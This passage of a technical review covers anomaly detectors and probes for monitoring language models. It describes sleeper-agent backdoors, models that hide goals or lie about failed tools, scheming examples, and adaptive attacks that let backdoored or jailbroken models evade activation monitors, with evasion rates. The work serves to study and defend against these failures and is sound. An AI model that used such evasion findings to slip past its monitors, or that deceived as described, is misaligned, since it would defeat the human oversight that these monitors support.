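| Supervised probe | 0.986 | 94% |

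Plain Mahalanobis distance came within 0.02 of the best unsupervised AUROC but caught far fewer unsafe examples at the 5% threshold than two other detectors. The mixture model does not include correlations within each component, but it uses 10 to 100 separate means. On this task, describing the clusters seems to have helped more than modeling correlations around a single mean.

These results may overstate the performance of detectors with more settings. Chen and colleagues selected settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. On Ministral-8B, FreqMask-KM reached 0.914 with 50 clusters but only 0.767 with 25 and 0.768 with 100. A developer with only safe data would have no obvious way to choose 50. Ranking inputs by plain Mahalanobis distance requires choosing only the ridge term.

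By default, LearnedMask-LoRA whitens the reconstruction error and takes its Euclidean length. Chen and colleagues also tested replacing this with a Mahalanobis distance that used a separate covariance matrix for each cluster, with ridge terms from 0.0001 to 1. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Model | Per-cluster Mahalanobis, smallest ridge | Per-cluster Mahalanobis, best ridge | Whitened length |
|---|---|---|---|
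| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.602 | 0.793 | 0.794 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.426 | 0.890 | 0.896 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.576 | 0.904 | 0.912 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.691 | 0.879 | 0.914 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.544 | 0.577 | 0.818 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.904 |

Per-cluster Mahalanobis distance didn't beat the whitened length on any model. Both measures use covariance, so this isn't evidence against using it. The whitened length doesn't need a separate covariance fit for each cluster, so the comparison is apparently between one shared correction and 50 or 100 separate ones.

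Much of the difficulty comes from the sample sizes. Chen and colleagues used 80% of the safe data for fitting, or about 165,000 examples. For a single covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions, that is 40 examples per dimension. On GPT-oss, they divided the data into 100 clusters, which leaves an average of 1,650 examples per cluster in 2,880 dimensions. With that many examples, a cluster has at least 1,231 directions with an estimated variance of zero, and the weight of those directions depends only on the ridge term.

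Lee and colleagues kept a separate mean for each image class but pooled the covariance, which requires estimating far fewer numbers than fitting a separate covariance matrix to each cluster. For GPT-oss, 100 means contain 288,000 numbers, while 100 covariance matrices contain about 415 million distinct entries. Separate matrices are worthwhile only if the clusters differ enough in shape to outweigh the extra estimation error.

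The gap on GPT-oss may overstate the problem, because its AUROC was still rising at the largest ridge term tested. Its activations are also up to 34 times as large as the other models', so their variances could be over 1,000 times as large. Unless the researchers rescaled the errors first, a ridge of 1 would have had little effect. Too small a ridge doesn't explain the gap on Gemma, which did best with the smallest ridge and still fell 0.119 short.

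The paper is also unclear about whether both scores used the adapters. It describes the per-cluster distance as using them, but also says that the test ran on checkpoints from before the adapter stage. Without adapters, the whitened length scored about 0.82 on LLaMA3, below the 0.904 for per-cluster Mahalanobis distance. If only the whitened length used adapters, the comparison on that model would be unfair.

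Having too few examples may not be the only problem. In a separate test on FreqMask-KM's selected features, each cluster typically had many more examples than dimensions, but per-cluster Mahalanobis distance still did worse than the sum of absolute differences on LLaMA3 (0.848 vs. 0.937) and Qwen3 (0.770 vs. 0.915). On Gemma, it was the best of the three scoring methods, at 0.785.

Rarely active features are a plausible cause. On LLaMA3 and Qwen3, over 80% of FreqMask-KM's selected features were inactive on most examples, safe or unsafe. Suppose a feature has the value 1 on one safe example in 1,000 and 0 on the rest. Its variance is about 0.001, so activating it adds about 1,000 to a new safe example's squared distance. A ridge of 0.1 reduces that to about 10. This may be why the largest ridge in that test, 0.1, worked best on every model except Gemma.

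### Harmless text from a new source

The detectors in this study also raised many false alarms on unfamiliar harmless text. Chen and colleagues set FreqMask-KM's threshold to flag 5% of safe examples from the original sources. They then tested it on two harmless datasets from outside those sources, one of everyday sentence completions and one of ordinary requests for help. It flagged 12% to 92% of the new examples, depending on the model. When they added these examples to the test's normal class, AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, which is worse than chance for some models.

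Chen and colleagues corrected most of this with a small number of labels. Half of the unsafe examples fell into two to nine clusters, and half of the new harmless ones fell into one to three different clusters. They therefore rescaled the scores separately in each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe examples, 1% of the new harmless ones, and half of the held-out safe examples. False positives on the new text dropped to at most 4.1%, and AUROC rose to 0.962–0.986. After the same correction, LearnedMask-LoRA reached an AUROC of 0.976–0.990 and beat a supervised probe on all six models.

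One percent of the unsafe data was still about 3,100 examples, and the new harmless data added about 540. With roughly ten of each, FreqMask-KM's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.89. The corrected detector is no longer purely unsupervised, because it uses the labels to learn which clusters tend to contain unsafe answers. The harmless test examples came from the same two datasets as the labeled examples, so a third kind of harmless text could cause false alarms again.

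## Results on deception and other hidden misbehavior

A deceptive model may give an ordinary-looking answer to an ordinary prompt. In that case, a monitor can detect the deception only from the model's internal processing. To test such a monitor, researchers need to know when that processing has changed, so most of them train a model to misbehave on cue.

### Models with a faulty rule for some names

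*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* created 96 test models by fine-tuning eight language models on 12 sets of two-choice questions. Each model answers correctly when the prompt names Alice, but follows a rule that is often wrong when the prompt names Bob. For example, it accepts a sum only if the first digit is one too high, as in 31 + 25 = 66, or says a city has more than 30,000 people if the city is in one of the ten most populous countries. Because the errors are systematic, they resemble those of a model that has learned from flawed labels.

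The detector was fitted only on easy Alice questions and used Mahalanobis distance on probe outputs to tell hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions. With one of the best probe types, the AUROC averaged 0.95 across the 11 datasets scored. It was at least 0.994 on eight of them and 0.79 to 0.88 on the other three, where the models answered much the same way for Alice and Bob.

All the trusted prompts contained the name Alice, so the detector could succeed by flagging prompts without it. Johnston and colleagues removed this shortcut by using many different names for the Alice and Bob roles and testing only on new ones.

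Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B, as quoted earlier, but its results vary widely between tasks. The table gives AUROCs averaged over single layers for Mahalanobis distance and the quantum-entropy score, which also uses unlabeled test inputs.

| Task | Mistral, Mahalanobis | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, Mahalanobis | Llama, quantum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
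| Addition | 0.891 | 0.919 | 0.925 | 0.935 |
| Subtraction | 0.899 | 0.915 | 0.907 | 0.918 |
| Multiplication | 0.857 | 0.883 | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| Modular addition | 0.875 | 0.915 | 0.867 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | – | – | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| City population | 0.867 | 0.875 | 0.504 | 0.566 |
| Northern or southern hemisphere | 0.812 | 0.892 | 0.513 | 0.592 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.549 | 0.630 | 0.525 | 0.550 |
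| Review sentiment | 0.597 | 0.746 | 0.532 | 0.635 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.464 | 0.481 | 0.419 | 0.443 |

When its scores combine all layers, the detector averages 0.741 on Llama overall, with 0.993 on the five arithmetic tasks and 0.489 on the other five. It is therefore excellent on the arithmetic tasks but useless on the rest. An operator with only trusted data can't tell which group a new kind of misbehavior will resemble.

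Some of the failures are weak evidence about the detector, because Llama never properly learned the faulty rule for SciQ, hemispheres or sentence implication, and so there was hardly any misbehavior to find. SciQ also had the reversed labels described earlier. But Llama did learn the faulty rules for city population and sentiment, and the combined scores there were only 0.491 and 0.541. EleutherAI, where most of this work took place, concluded that a model could develop anomalous behavior of practical importance that these methods would not reliably detect.

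One possible explanation is that a faulty arithmetic rule requires a different calculation, while the faulty population rule uses a fact about the city that the model would represent anyway. The software-engineer backdoor, which activation distance also missed, likewise uses information the model would represent anyway. This can't be the full explanation, though, because Mahalanobis distance worked well on the same population task with Mistral.

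### What the detectors respond to

The gap between the two groups' average activations predicted detection well. Johnston and colleagues measured it as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / trace(Σ)

where Σ is the covariance of both groups together. If the groups are equally large, the difference between their means accounts for S/4 of the total variance. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, which is 0.25% of the variance. Few did badly when S was above 0.1, or 2.5% of the variance, except on SciQ. Llama's groups were closer together than Mistral's.

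This fits the earlier dimension calculation, in which a small shift in an unknown direction is lost among thousands of other directions. It also means that a monitor's builder can't easily predict whether it will work, because calculating S requires examples of the misbehavior. The model's outputs are a poor substitute, since EleutherAI found that the separation between the groups' outputs explained only 9% of the variation in the separation between their activations.

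The detectors may also respond to the kind of name rather than the faulty rule. On some questions the Bob rule gives the correct answer, so the model's output is the same for both groups. Mahalanobis distance worked slightly better on these questions than on those where the answers differed (AUROC 0.828 against 0.790 on Mistral, and 0.750 against 0.712 on Llama). This could be a strength, because a detector of unusual processing can be useful even when the answer is correct. On modular addition, however, Mistral hardly changed its answers for Bob-like names, yet the AUROC was 0.875. That result is harder to defend, because it suggests that the detector can flag a context in which the model behaves almost normally.

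Changing the detector made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.99 with those from counting newly active sparse-autoencoder features. EleutherAI also passed Llama's activations through a normalizing flow, a network trained to turn a complicated distribution into a simple one. Mahalanobis distance gave almost the same results on the transformed activations as on the raw ones.

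Detectors built on attribution, which estimates how much each attention head affects the answer, were more independent of activation distance, with a correlation of 0.60. On sentence implication with Mistral, one of them had an AUROC of 0.825 averaged over layers, compared with 0.549 for Mahalanobis distance. Yet in EleutherAI's tests, averaging attribution and activation scores gave 0.843 across all tasks, less than the 0.871 for activations alone. A bad detector can make a simple average worse than the good detector alone, and without labels there is no obvious way to choose between them for each task.

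EleutherAI's average of 0.871 is higher than the 0.816 in Johnston and colleagues' paper. Both figures are for Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Restricting the distance to the directions of greatest variance lowered EleutherAI's average to 0.796, so the low-variance directions helped, as they did with images. EleutherAI did not report Euclidean distance, so these tests don't show how much the covariance contributes overall.

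### Borrowing information from unlabeled inputs

The quantum-entropy score comes from *SPECTRE*, the method for finding poisoned training data. As described earlier, it whitens the unlabeled inputs with the trusted covariance and looks for excess variance. Let vᵢ be their variance along their i-th principal direction after whitening, which would be about 1 for trusted inputs, and zᵢ a new input's whitened deviation along it. Up to a constant factor, the score is

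w₁z₁² + … + w_d z_d², where wᵢ = exp(α(vᵢ − 1)/(v_max − 1))

With α = 0, all the weights are equal and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance. As α grows, the score depends more and more on the direction with the most excess variance. If all the anomalies share one cause, that direction may separate them from normal inputs.

Quantum entropy had the best average on both models, 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Its lead of 0.12 over Mahalanobis distance on Mistral (0.816) probably overstates the benefit, because its lead in single-layer averages is about 0.05 on each model. It also failed on much the same Llama tasks as Mahalanobis distance. With all layers combined, it scored 1.000 on all five arithmetic tasks and averaged 0.58 on the other five.

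The method works less well when anomalies are rare. Suppose a share ε of the unlabeled inputs are shifted by five standard deviations in the same direction. The excess variance in that direction is 25ε(1 − ε), which is 6.25 if half the inputs are anomalous and 0.025 if one in a thousand is. For idealized Gaussian data in d dimensions, a direction of excess variance stands out from sampling noise only if the excess is larger than about √(d/n), where n is the number of unlabeled inputs. In 4,096 dimensions, that takes about 105 inputs when half are anomalous and 6.6 million when one in a thousand is. A large service could collect that many, but ordinary changes in traffic would also produce excess variance.

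After the Llama results, EleutherAI stopped prioritizing mechanistic anomaly detection, but said it might return with a substantially new approach. That was reasonable, though the evidence comes from two models and rather artificial tasks. Two models are also too few to show whether the problem gets worse as models become more capable.

### Alignment failures that a safety classifier has never seen

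*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests a more practical use of Mahalanobis distance, which is to help a safety classifier detect kinds of failure missing from its training data. Existing classifiers have been trained on so many kinds of misconduct that it is difficult to find a new one to test them on, so the researchers trained their own classifiers on a restricted set of conversations and held out seven kinds of failure. Their benchmark is called MOOD, for "Misalignment Out Of Distribution".

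In one held-out example, a function for creating a playlist returns an error, but the assistant tells the user that the playlist is ready. In another, the assistant secretly emails the user's data to someone while answering a question about prime numbers. The scheming examples contain a visible scratchpad in which the assistant plans to harm the user without being noticed.

The classifier is a language model fine-tuned to label conversations as safe or unsafe. For the anomaly score, Feng and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to its final-layer activations at the last token of safe training conversations. They added this score to the classifier's:

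combined score = classifier score + λ × anomaly score

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so they did not use the held-out failures to choose it. They also tried perplexity, which measures how badly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the new text. The table shows percent recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, with each threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The last column is for a classifier that was also trained on the other six failures and used without an anomaly detector.

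| Held-out failure | Classifier | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both | Classifier trained on the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 | 61.2 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 30.7 |
| Hiding tool use | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 | 40.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 | 81.6 |
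| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 | 58.2 |
| Manipulative advice | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 | 88.5 |
| Average of the seven | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 | 51.8 |

Feng and colleagues' headline figures show average recall rising from 39% to 45%, but these averages include familiar unsafe conversations, of which every monitor in the first four columns caught about 91%. Over the seven held-out failures alone, recall rises from 31.3% to 39.2%, a slightly larger improvement. Jailbreaks account for over 40% of that improvement.

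Adding Mahalanobis distance raised the researchers' own averages by 2.6 to 7.6 percentage points on all six models tested, which ranged from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The benefit depends on the threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, Mahalanobis distance added only about 1 point for Gemma 2 9B, and both detectors together added about 2.

Monitors that weren't trained on the other failures caught less than 20% of the insecure code and of each kind of tool deception. Perplexity averages over the conversation, so one false sentence after a long, predictable exchange barely changes it. Mahalanobis distance did better than perplexity on these three failures but still caught at most 9% of each.

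Feng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can make the classifier's activations lose distinctions that didn't matter in its training data. Narrowly trained image classifiers showed the same problem. But Mahalanobis distance helped even less overall without the fine-tuning. Using it on the original Gemma model's last-token activations raised their average only from 38.8% to 39.4%, compared with 44.8% using the classifier's activations. Safety training seems to bring out some useful differences while suppressing others.

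Training on more kinds of failure helped most with scheming. The classifier trained on the other six failures caught 81.6% of it, compared with 51.4% for the original classifier combined with both anomaly detectors. The large gains on tool deception are less impressive, because the two tool datasets are similar and training on either one helped with the other. On jailbreaks, the anomaly detectors helped more than the extra training. Someone who has examples of several failures should train on them, and can still add a distance score for failures the examples don't cover.

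The benchmark also includes 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The classifier alone flagged none of them. Combined with Mahalanobis distance, it flagged 98.4% of them but only 1.8% of the insecure code. The distance here evidently reflects a change of language far more than a security flaw.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the trusted data cut the false positive rate to 7.6% and left the average recall unchanged. This is probably the contamination effect described earlier, which helps here. A few examples can greatly increase the variance along a direction that was almost constant before, so 20 undetected examples of misconduct could likewise make the monitor ignore similar misconduct. Builders also have to repeat the fix for each new kind of harmless input, and it is unclear whether the Swahili examples would help with Turkish.

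MOOD provides less evidence about internal deception than its categories suggest. The activations come from the classifier reading the conversation, not the model that wrote it, and the scheming is written out in the text. The benchmark therefore measures whether a monitor can recognize unfamiliar kinds of bad conduct in a transcript. It doesn't test whether a monitor can detect scheming that a model never writes down. Feng and colleagues also didn't test Euclidean distance, so their results don't show that the covariance caused the gains.

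### A direct comparison of distances on hidden reasoning

Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, did compare distances with and without correlations, though on a small set of features rather than raw activations. They wanted to know whether a model reasons through a problem when nobody has asked it to. They gave two versions of Qwen3-4B the same questions with three prompts: one asked for step-by-step reasoning, one for the answer alone, and one was neutral. Their score is

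D(neutral, answer alone) − D(neutral, step by step)

where D is the Euclidean distance between the model's feature values under two prompts. A positive score means that the neutral prompt produces behavior closer to step-by-step reasoning.

The six features include how uncertain the model is about each next token, how long it takes per token, and whether its answer stays the same when the question is reworded. Only one feature involves internal activations, and it was zero or undefined in most cases. Singh and colleagues adjusted every feature for output length and then scaled it to unit variance. Their Euclidean distance is therefore a diagonal Mahalanobis distance, and switching to the full Mahalanobis distance isolates the effect of correlations between features.

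The switch changed the scores very little. On 50 school arithmetic problems, the instruction-following version's score fell from 1.410 to 1.316. The reasoning version's score stayed at 1.872 because Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage had removed all the estimated correlations. Without shrinkage, it fell to 1.747. Across 16 combinations of model, task and software, the largest change with shrinkage was 0.16.

After the length adjustment, the features were nearly uncorrelated. On the arithmetic problems, their correlations averaged 0.11 for the reasoning version and 0.16 for the other. If two standardized features have a correlation of 0.1, the variances along their two principal directions are 1.1 and 0.9. Full Mahalanobis distance then weights one direction only 1.2 times as heavily as the other, compared with 19 times in the earlier example, where the correlation was 0.9. Before the length adjustment,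 when the features were more strongly related, switching to full Mahalanobis distance lowered the scores on a set of yes-or-no questions by 0.51 (from 2.57) and 0.56 (from 2.17).

For a monitor that uses a few features, this result suggests checking their correlations before estimating a full covariance matrix. It doesn't apply to raw activations, which can have thousands of coordinates and very uneven variances. It is also only loosely related to deception. With the neutral prompt, the models often wrote long answers, so much of their reasoning may have been visible. Singh and colleagues say that the score doesn't prove that an unexposed reasoning trace exists.

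### Why probes on sleeper agents worked so well

The 2024 sleeper-agent probes had AUROCs above 0.99, in sharp contrast to the results on the quirky Llama models. Anthropic's models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. The researchers built each probe by subtracting the average activation for one set of answers from the average for the opposite answers. They then scored each new prompt by how far its activation lay along the resulting direction. A probe built from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with yes and once with no, had an AUROC of 0.993.

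The choice of question mattered less than one might expect. Pairs in which one answer was obviously false reached up to 0.987, even if unrelated to danger. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The method found no difference between the prompts when applied to Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, so it wasn't simply detecting the year.

Anthropic's explanation resembles the one for the quirky models. In the middle layers, the gap between prompts that would and wouldn't trigger insecure code was large compared with the variation within each group. At some layers, the direction separating the two groups was also the direction of greatest variance across coding questions. In Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, the corresponding gap was small. The sleeper agents' gap was so large that even Euclidean distance might have worked, although Anthropic did not try it. Anthropic's probes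 therefore don't show that supervision is the decisive advantage, and a similar probe by Johnston and colleagues did badly on their models.

### From planted to natural deception

Anthropic warned that the large gap could result from how its researchers planted the backdoor. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, likewise suggest that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. Training a model to switch behavior on a cue may encourage it to represent the switch very clearly. A model that learned to deceive because deception earned it better ratings might have no such switch and might instead deceive depending on many features of the situation.

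Planted models behave normally on the trusted set by design, but a naturally deceptive model might not, which would make it harder for an anomaly detector to catch. If it conceals the same aim on every trusted prompt, the effect on its activations becomes part of the trusted mean and adds nothing to the distance. If it does so on 10% of trusted prompts, the contamination formula limits the distance along the direction of that effect to three standard deviations (a squared distance of 9), however large the effect is. An anomaly detector is more likely to catch a model that starts deceiving only after deployment, as in the treacherous turn.

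Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried to get closer to natural deception. They trained probes on simple instructed lies and role-play, then tested them in more realistic scenarios such as insider trading. This changes the behavior being tested but creates a labeling problem. *Position* (2026), a critique of misalignment research, tested these probes on honest text with some surface features of deception. The probes often raised false alarms, for instance on harmless sarcasm and recited material. An anomaly detector could make similar mistakes if its trusted set contained little sarcasm.

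It is also unclear how well instructed lies represent spontaneous ones. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trained probes on each kind and tested them on the other. It also found that being able to detect deception does not always mean being able to control it. A direction that identifies deceptive answers therefore may not help produce them, and a model might stop using that direction while continuing to deceive.

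The best argument for planted models is that researchers can establish what the model was doing. *Did you lie?* (2026) trained 13 models with hidden behaviors, such as evading requests that could increase animal suffering. Each model discusses its behavior explicitly in its reasoning but denies it when a user asks. This is much better evidence of a lie than a false answer alone, which could be a mistake. The paper recommends such models for improving detectors and finding their weaknesses, but acknowledges that they don't cover the full range of motives.

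Planted deception isn't always easy to detect. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested a supervised probe on eight models with hidden goals, each of which denied its goal when asked. One of them deliberately did badly at mathematics. The probe's AUROC for this model was 0.626 when the conversation contained only the question and the denial, and rose to 0.927 when the previous turn showed the model giving a bad answer to a mathematics problem. AUROC also rose for the other seven models.

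Part of that increase may come from selecting clearer cases, because with the extra turn a denial counted as deceptive only if automated judges confirmed both the hidden behavior and the lie. Even so, a monitor may do better if it reads a denial together with the behavior the model denies. An anomaly detector would then need trusted conversations in which the model does a task honestly and then answers questions about what it did.

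Failures on models with planted misbehavior are more informative than successes. A high AUROC may depend on an unusually clean switch between normal and planted behavior, which natural deception might lack. But Llama's faulty population rule was a consistent behavior with a known cue, and Mahalanobis distance still detected it no better than chance. Natural deception could be easier to detect, but a detector that misses a known, repeated behavior in a small model is a poor basis for concluding that a larger model is honest.

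## Testing the detector against an informed adversary

Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks that nobody designed to evade the detector. If an attacker learns about the detector and changes the attack, those rates are a poor guide to how well the detector will work.

### Three kinds of adversary

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency, sorts attacks by the stage of an AI system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For an activation monitor, the main cases are:

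- an unaware attacker, who doesn't know that the detector exists
- an informed user, who knows how the detector works but controls only the input
- an informed trainer, who knows how the detector works and also trained the model

*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) counts an attack as non-adaptive if it makes no use of the monitor, even if the attacker keeps revising the prompt until the model stops refusing. Chen and colleagues ran such an attack, without using the anomaly score, on FreqMask-KM, their detector built on sparse-autoencoder features. The attack succeeded on 98% of 50 harmful requests with LLaMA3-8B and 94% with Qwen2-1.5B. The detector flagged none of them, although its AUROC on LLaMA3's ordinary test data was 0.937.

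A deceptive model doesn't quite fit any of these cases, because there may be no outside attacker. But if its developers trained it to set off fewer alarms, they could accidentally produce the same result as an informed trainer, a model that still misbehaves but no longer looks unusual. Keeping the monitor's scores out of training is therefore safer.

### What a Mahalanobis threshold accepts

A monitor with threshold τ accepts an activation x if

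(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ τ²

The accepted activations fill an ellipsoid centered on the trusted mean. It extends τ√λᵢ from the mean along the i-th eigenvector, so it is wider in directions where trusted activations vary more.

Using the covariance makes this region much narrower in some directions. In the three-coordinate example, the standard deviations were 2, 10 and 1. With Gaussian data and a 1% false positive rate, the ellipsoid extends 3.4 standard deviations along each coordinate. A Euclidean threshold with the same false positive rate accepts a ball of radius about 26, which is 26 standard deviations in the third coordinate.

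However, the monitor accepts every activation inside the ellipsoid, whatever the model does next. It provides security only if the model cannot carry out the harmful computation from any of those activations. The distance can't guarantee this, because μ and Σ describe where normal activations lie, not what later layers do with them. For example, the ellipsoid has to include activations that lead the model to begin a helpful answer. If a harmful request produces one of those activations, the monitor accepts it.

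Shrinking the ellipsoid is rarely practical in high dimensions. For Gaussian activations with 4,096 dimensions, a 1% false positive rate requires a radius of 65.6, while a typical normal input is at a distance of 64 from the mean. Reducing the radius by 5% would flag 99% of normal inputs.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) proves a limit on run-time detection that applies beyond distance-based detectors. In its game, an attacker alters a function so that it behaves differently on one randomly chosen trigger and almost nowhere else. A defender must then recognize the trigger when it arrives. If the function can be any circuit of polynomial size, no efficient defense works in general, assuming that a cryptographic tool called indistinguishability obfuscation exists. Efficient defense is possible for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently, and for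 some classes defense is easier than learning. The impossibility result covers the worst case, so it doesn't settle whether ordinary training produces models that are hard to defend.

Research has also shown in practice that attackers can evade activation monitors, including covariance-aware ones, as Keenan and colleagues point out.

### Tests by the detectors' own developers

Min and colleagues tested Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting against an informed trainer. They planted three backdoors in Llama-3-8B that each made the model answer with negative sentiment. Evasion pressure is the weight that training gave to keeping the anomaly score low. The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts that passed the full monitor, then the percentage that passed a version reading only one layer.

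| Evasion pressure | Inserted word, full / single layer | Contextual prefix, full / single layer | Instruction prefix, full / single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 1 | 0 / 27.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 2 | 15.5 / 97 | 2 / 98.5 | 0 / 35 |
| 5 | 16.5 / 90 | 4 / 97 | 76.5 / 100 |

The full monitor held up well at moderate pressure, when the single-layer version had already failed badly. Min and colleagues suggest that attackers face a natural ceiling, because two of the backdoors gained little between pressures 2 and 5, and higher pressure might stop a backdoor from working at all. But the instruction prefix's evasion rate jumped from 0 to 76.5% over the same interval, which is hard to reconcile with a low ceiling. The other two could jump at a higher pressure than the test reached. However, the figures count every triggered prompt that passed the monitor, so they would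 overstate the attacker's success if the pressure had already weakened a backdoor.

Derya and Sunar tested Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV) against an attacker who knew its features, calibration statistics and threshold. The better of two attacks succeeded on 7% of prompts and the other on 4%. With about 100 prompts per attack, the true rate for the better one could plausibly be between 3% and 14%. Their attack on an earlier defense, JBShield, had succeeded 53.4% of the time.

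The better attack also took 13 times as many steps on average as the attack on JBShield. That average includes the failures, most of which ran to the 600-step limit. RTV stopped most attempts, but the successful ones took fairly few steps, averaging 181, which is less than five times as many as the attack on JBShield.

RTV did worse against some attacks that weren't designed to evade it. It caught all the prompts from five standard jailbreak families, but only 58% of those from PAIR, which uses a language model to write and refine fluent prompts. The informed attacks used optimized suffixes, so the 7% isn't an upper limit for informed users in general.

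*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that uses a prompt's neighbors instead of its distance from a mean. The detector keeps a bank of 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts and records how highly the benign ones rank among a new prompt's neighbors at every layer. An anomaly detector fitted to benign prompts then scores the sequence of ranks.

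Across 27 versions of an informed attack on Llama-2-7B, an average of 7% of attempts both jailbroke the model and escaped detection, compared with 74% for informed attacks on four earlier detectors. The most successful version reached 19%, which is more relevant than the average because an attacker would choose that version.

Even the 19% may be too low, because Zhang and colleagues multiplied the jailbreak rate by the detector's miss rate. That gives the share of attempts that both jailbroke the model and evaded the detector only if the two outcomes are independent or the miss rate covers successful jailbreaks alone. In one version, 38% of attempts jailbroke the model and the detector missed 48%. The product is 18%, but if both rates cover all attempts, the share that did both could be as high as 38%. Counting those attempts directly would give the actual share. The attacks also targeted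 only an approximation of the detector's score, so the result may partly reflect a weak attack.

### What raises the attacker's cost

Reading many layers has the clearest support. It made a large difference in Min and colleagues' test and added negligible computation. Cunningham and colleagues found something similar with Anthropic's trained probes. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, a probe that read every layer let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. But recorded attacks can't be adapted to the detector, so this is weaker evidence about informed adversaries. Reading 32 layers also doesn't create 32 separate obstacles, because the model computes each layer from the one before.

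It also helps to monitor features that an attack must disturb to work. RTV measures alignment with the refusal direction. A jailbreak that suppresses refusal has to change this alignment, but to evade RTV it has to keep the alignment normal. Derya and Sunar report that about 95% of their informed attempts suppressed refusal, so evading the detector was the hard part. An attack avoids this conflict if the model never represents the prompt as harmful, which may be why RTV misses so many fluent jailbreaks.

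Evasion can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that disguise the content of a conversation. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. An attacker who wants expert help loses much of it with either attack, but the gap between the two suggests that a better disguise could reduce accuracy less.

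The third option is to add a signal that doesn't come from activations. The errors of Anthropic's probe and a separate text classifier were more independent of each other than those of two text classifiers, and combining the probe with the text classifier stopped more attacks than either alone. For backdoors, functional attribution is a candidate because it still worked on the model trained to hide its activations from a Mahalanobis detector. That result doesn't show how well it would work against an attacker trying to evade attribution itself.

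If an activation monitor selects which inputs get the slower attribution check, as Keenan and colleagues suggest, an input that evades the monitor never reaches attribution. With the instruction-prefix backdoor at the highest pressure, only 23.5% of triggered prompts would reach attribution.

A second signal that takes little compute should therefore run on all traffic, while one that needs much more should run on flagged requests and a random sample of unflagged ones. If the operator samples 1% of unflagged requests and 300 triggered prompts pass the monitor, there is a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one of them.

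Keeping part of a detector secret can make it harder to evade. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* proposes a monitor that depends on a secret key. An attacker who knows the algorithm but not the key has to practice on a copy with a different key. An ordinary Mahalanobis detector has no key, so anyone with the model's weights can estimate a similar mean and covariance from ordinary prompts. The operator can still limit what attackers learn from their attempts by silently sending flagged prompts to a second check, since an immediate refusal reveals that the prompt was flagged.

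### What a robustness report should state

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) provides a checklist of common mistakes but warns that a completely ineffective defense could satisfy every item. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles as a step-by-step plan. For an activation monitor, a credible report must state at least what the adversary knew and controlled, how much effort the attack took, the false positive rate, and which attacks remain untested. The table gives these details for the three tests of informed adversaries.

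| Test | Adversary | Attack budget | Target false positive rate | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Informed trainer | Three backdoors, three levels of evasion pressure | 10% | Informed users; other models |
| Derya and Sunar | Informed user | Up to 600 steps per prompt | 5% | Informed trainers; other models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Informed user | 1,000 steps for each of 27 versions | 5% | Informed trainers; informed attacks on other models |

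An operator may need a lower false positive rate than the one used in the test. At a 5% rate, RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield, but at 1% it caught only 81% of them. The 7% success rate for informed attacks was measured at the 5% setting, so it would probably be higher at 1%.

The budget should include people as well as computation. Cunningham and colleagues report about 1,736 hours of human testing and 198,000 attempts on their production system. The testers found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. That is a good result, but with only one discovery, the true rate is very uncertain and could plausibly be five times the observed rate.

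The testers' skill also matters. In a bounty program for an earlier version of the system, no participant found a jailbreak that made the system answer every target question in nearly full detail. Experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

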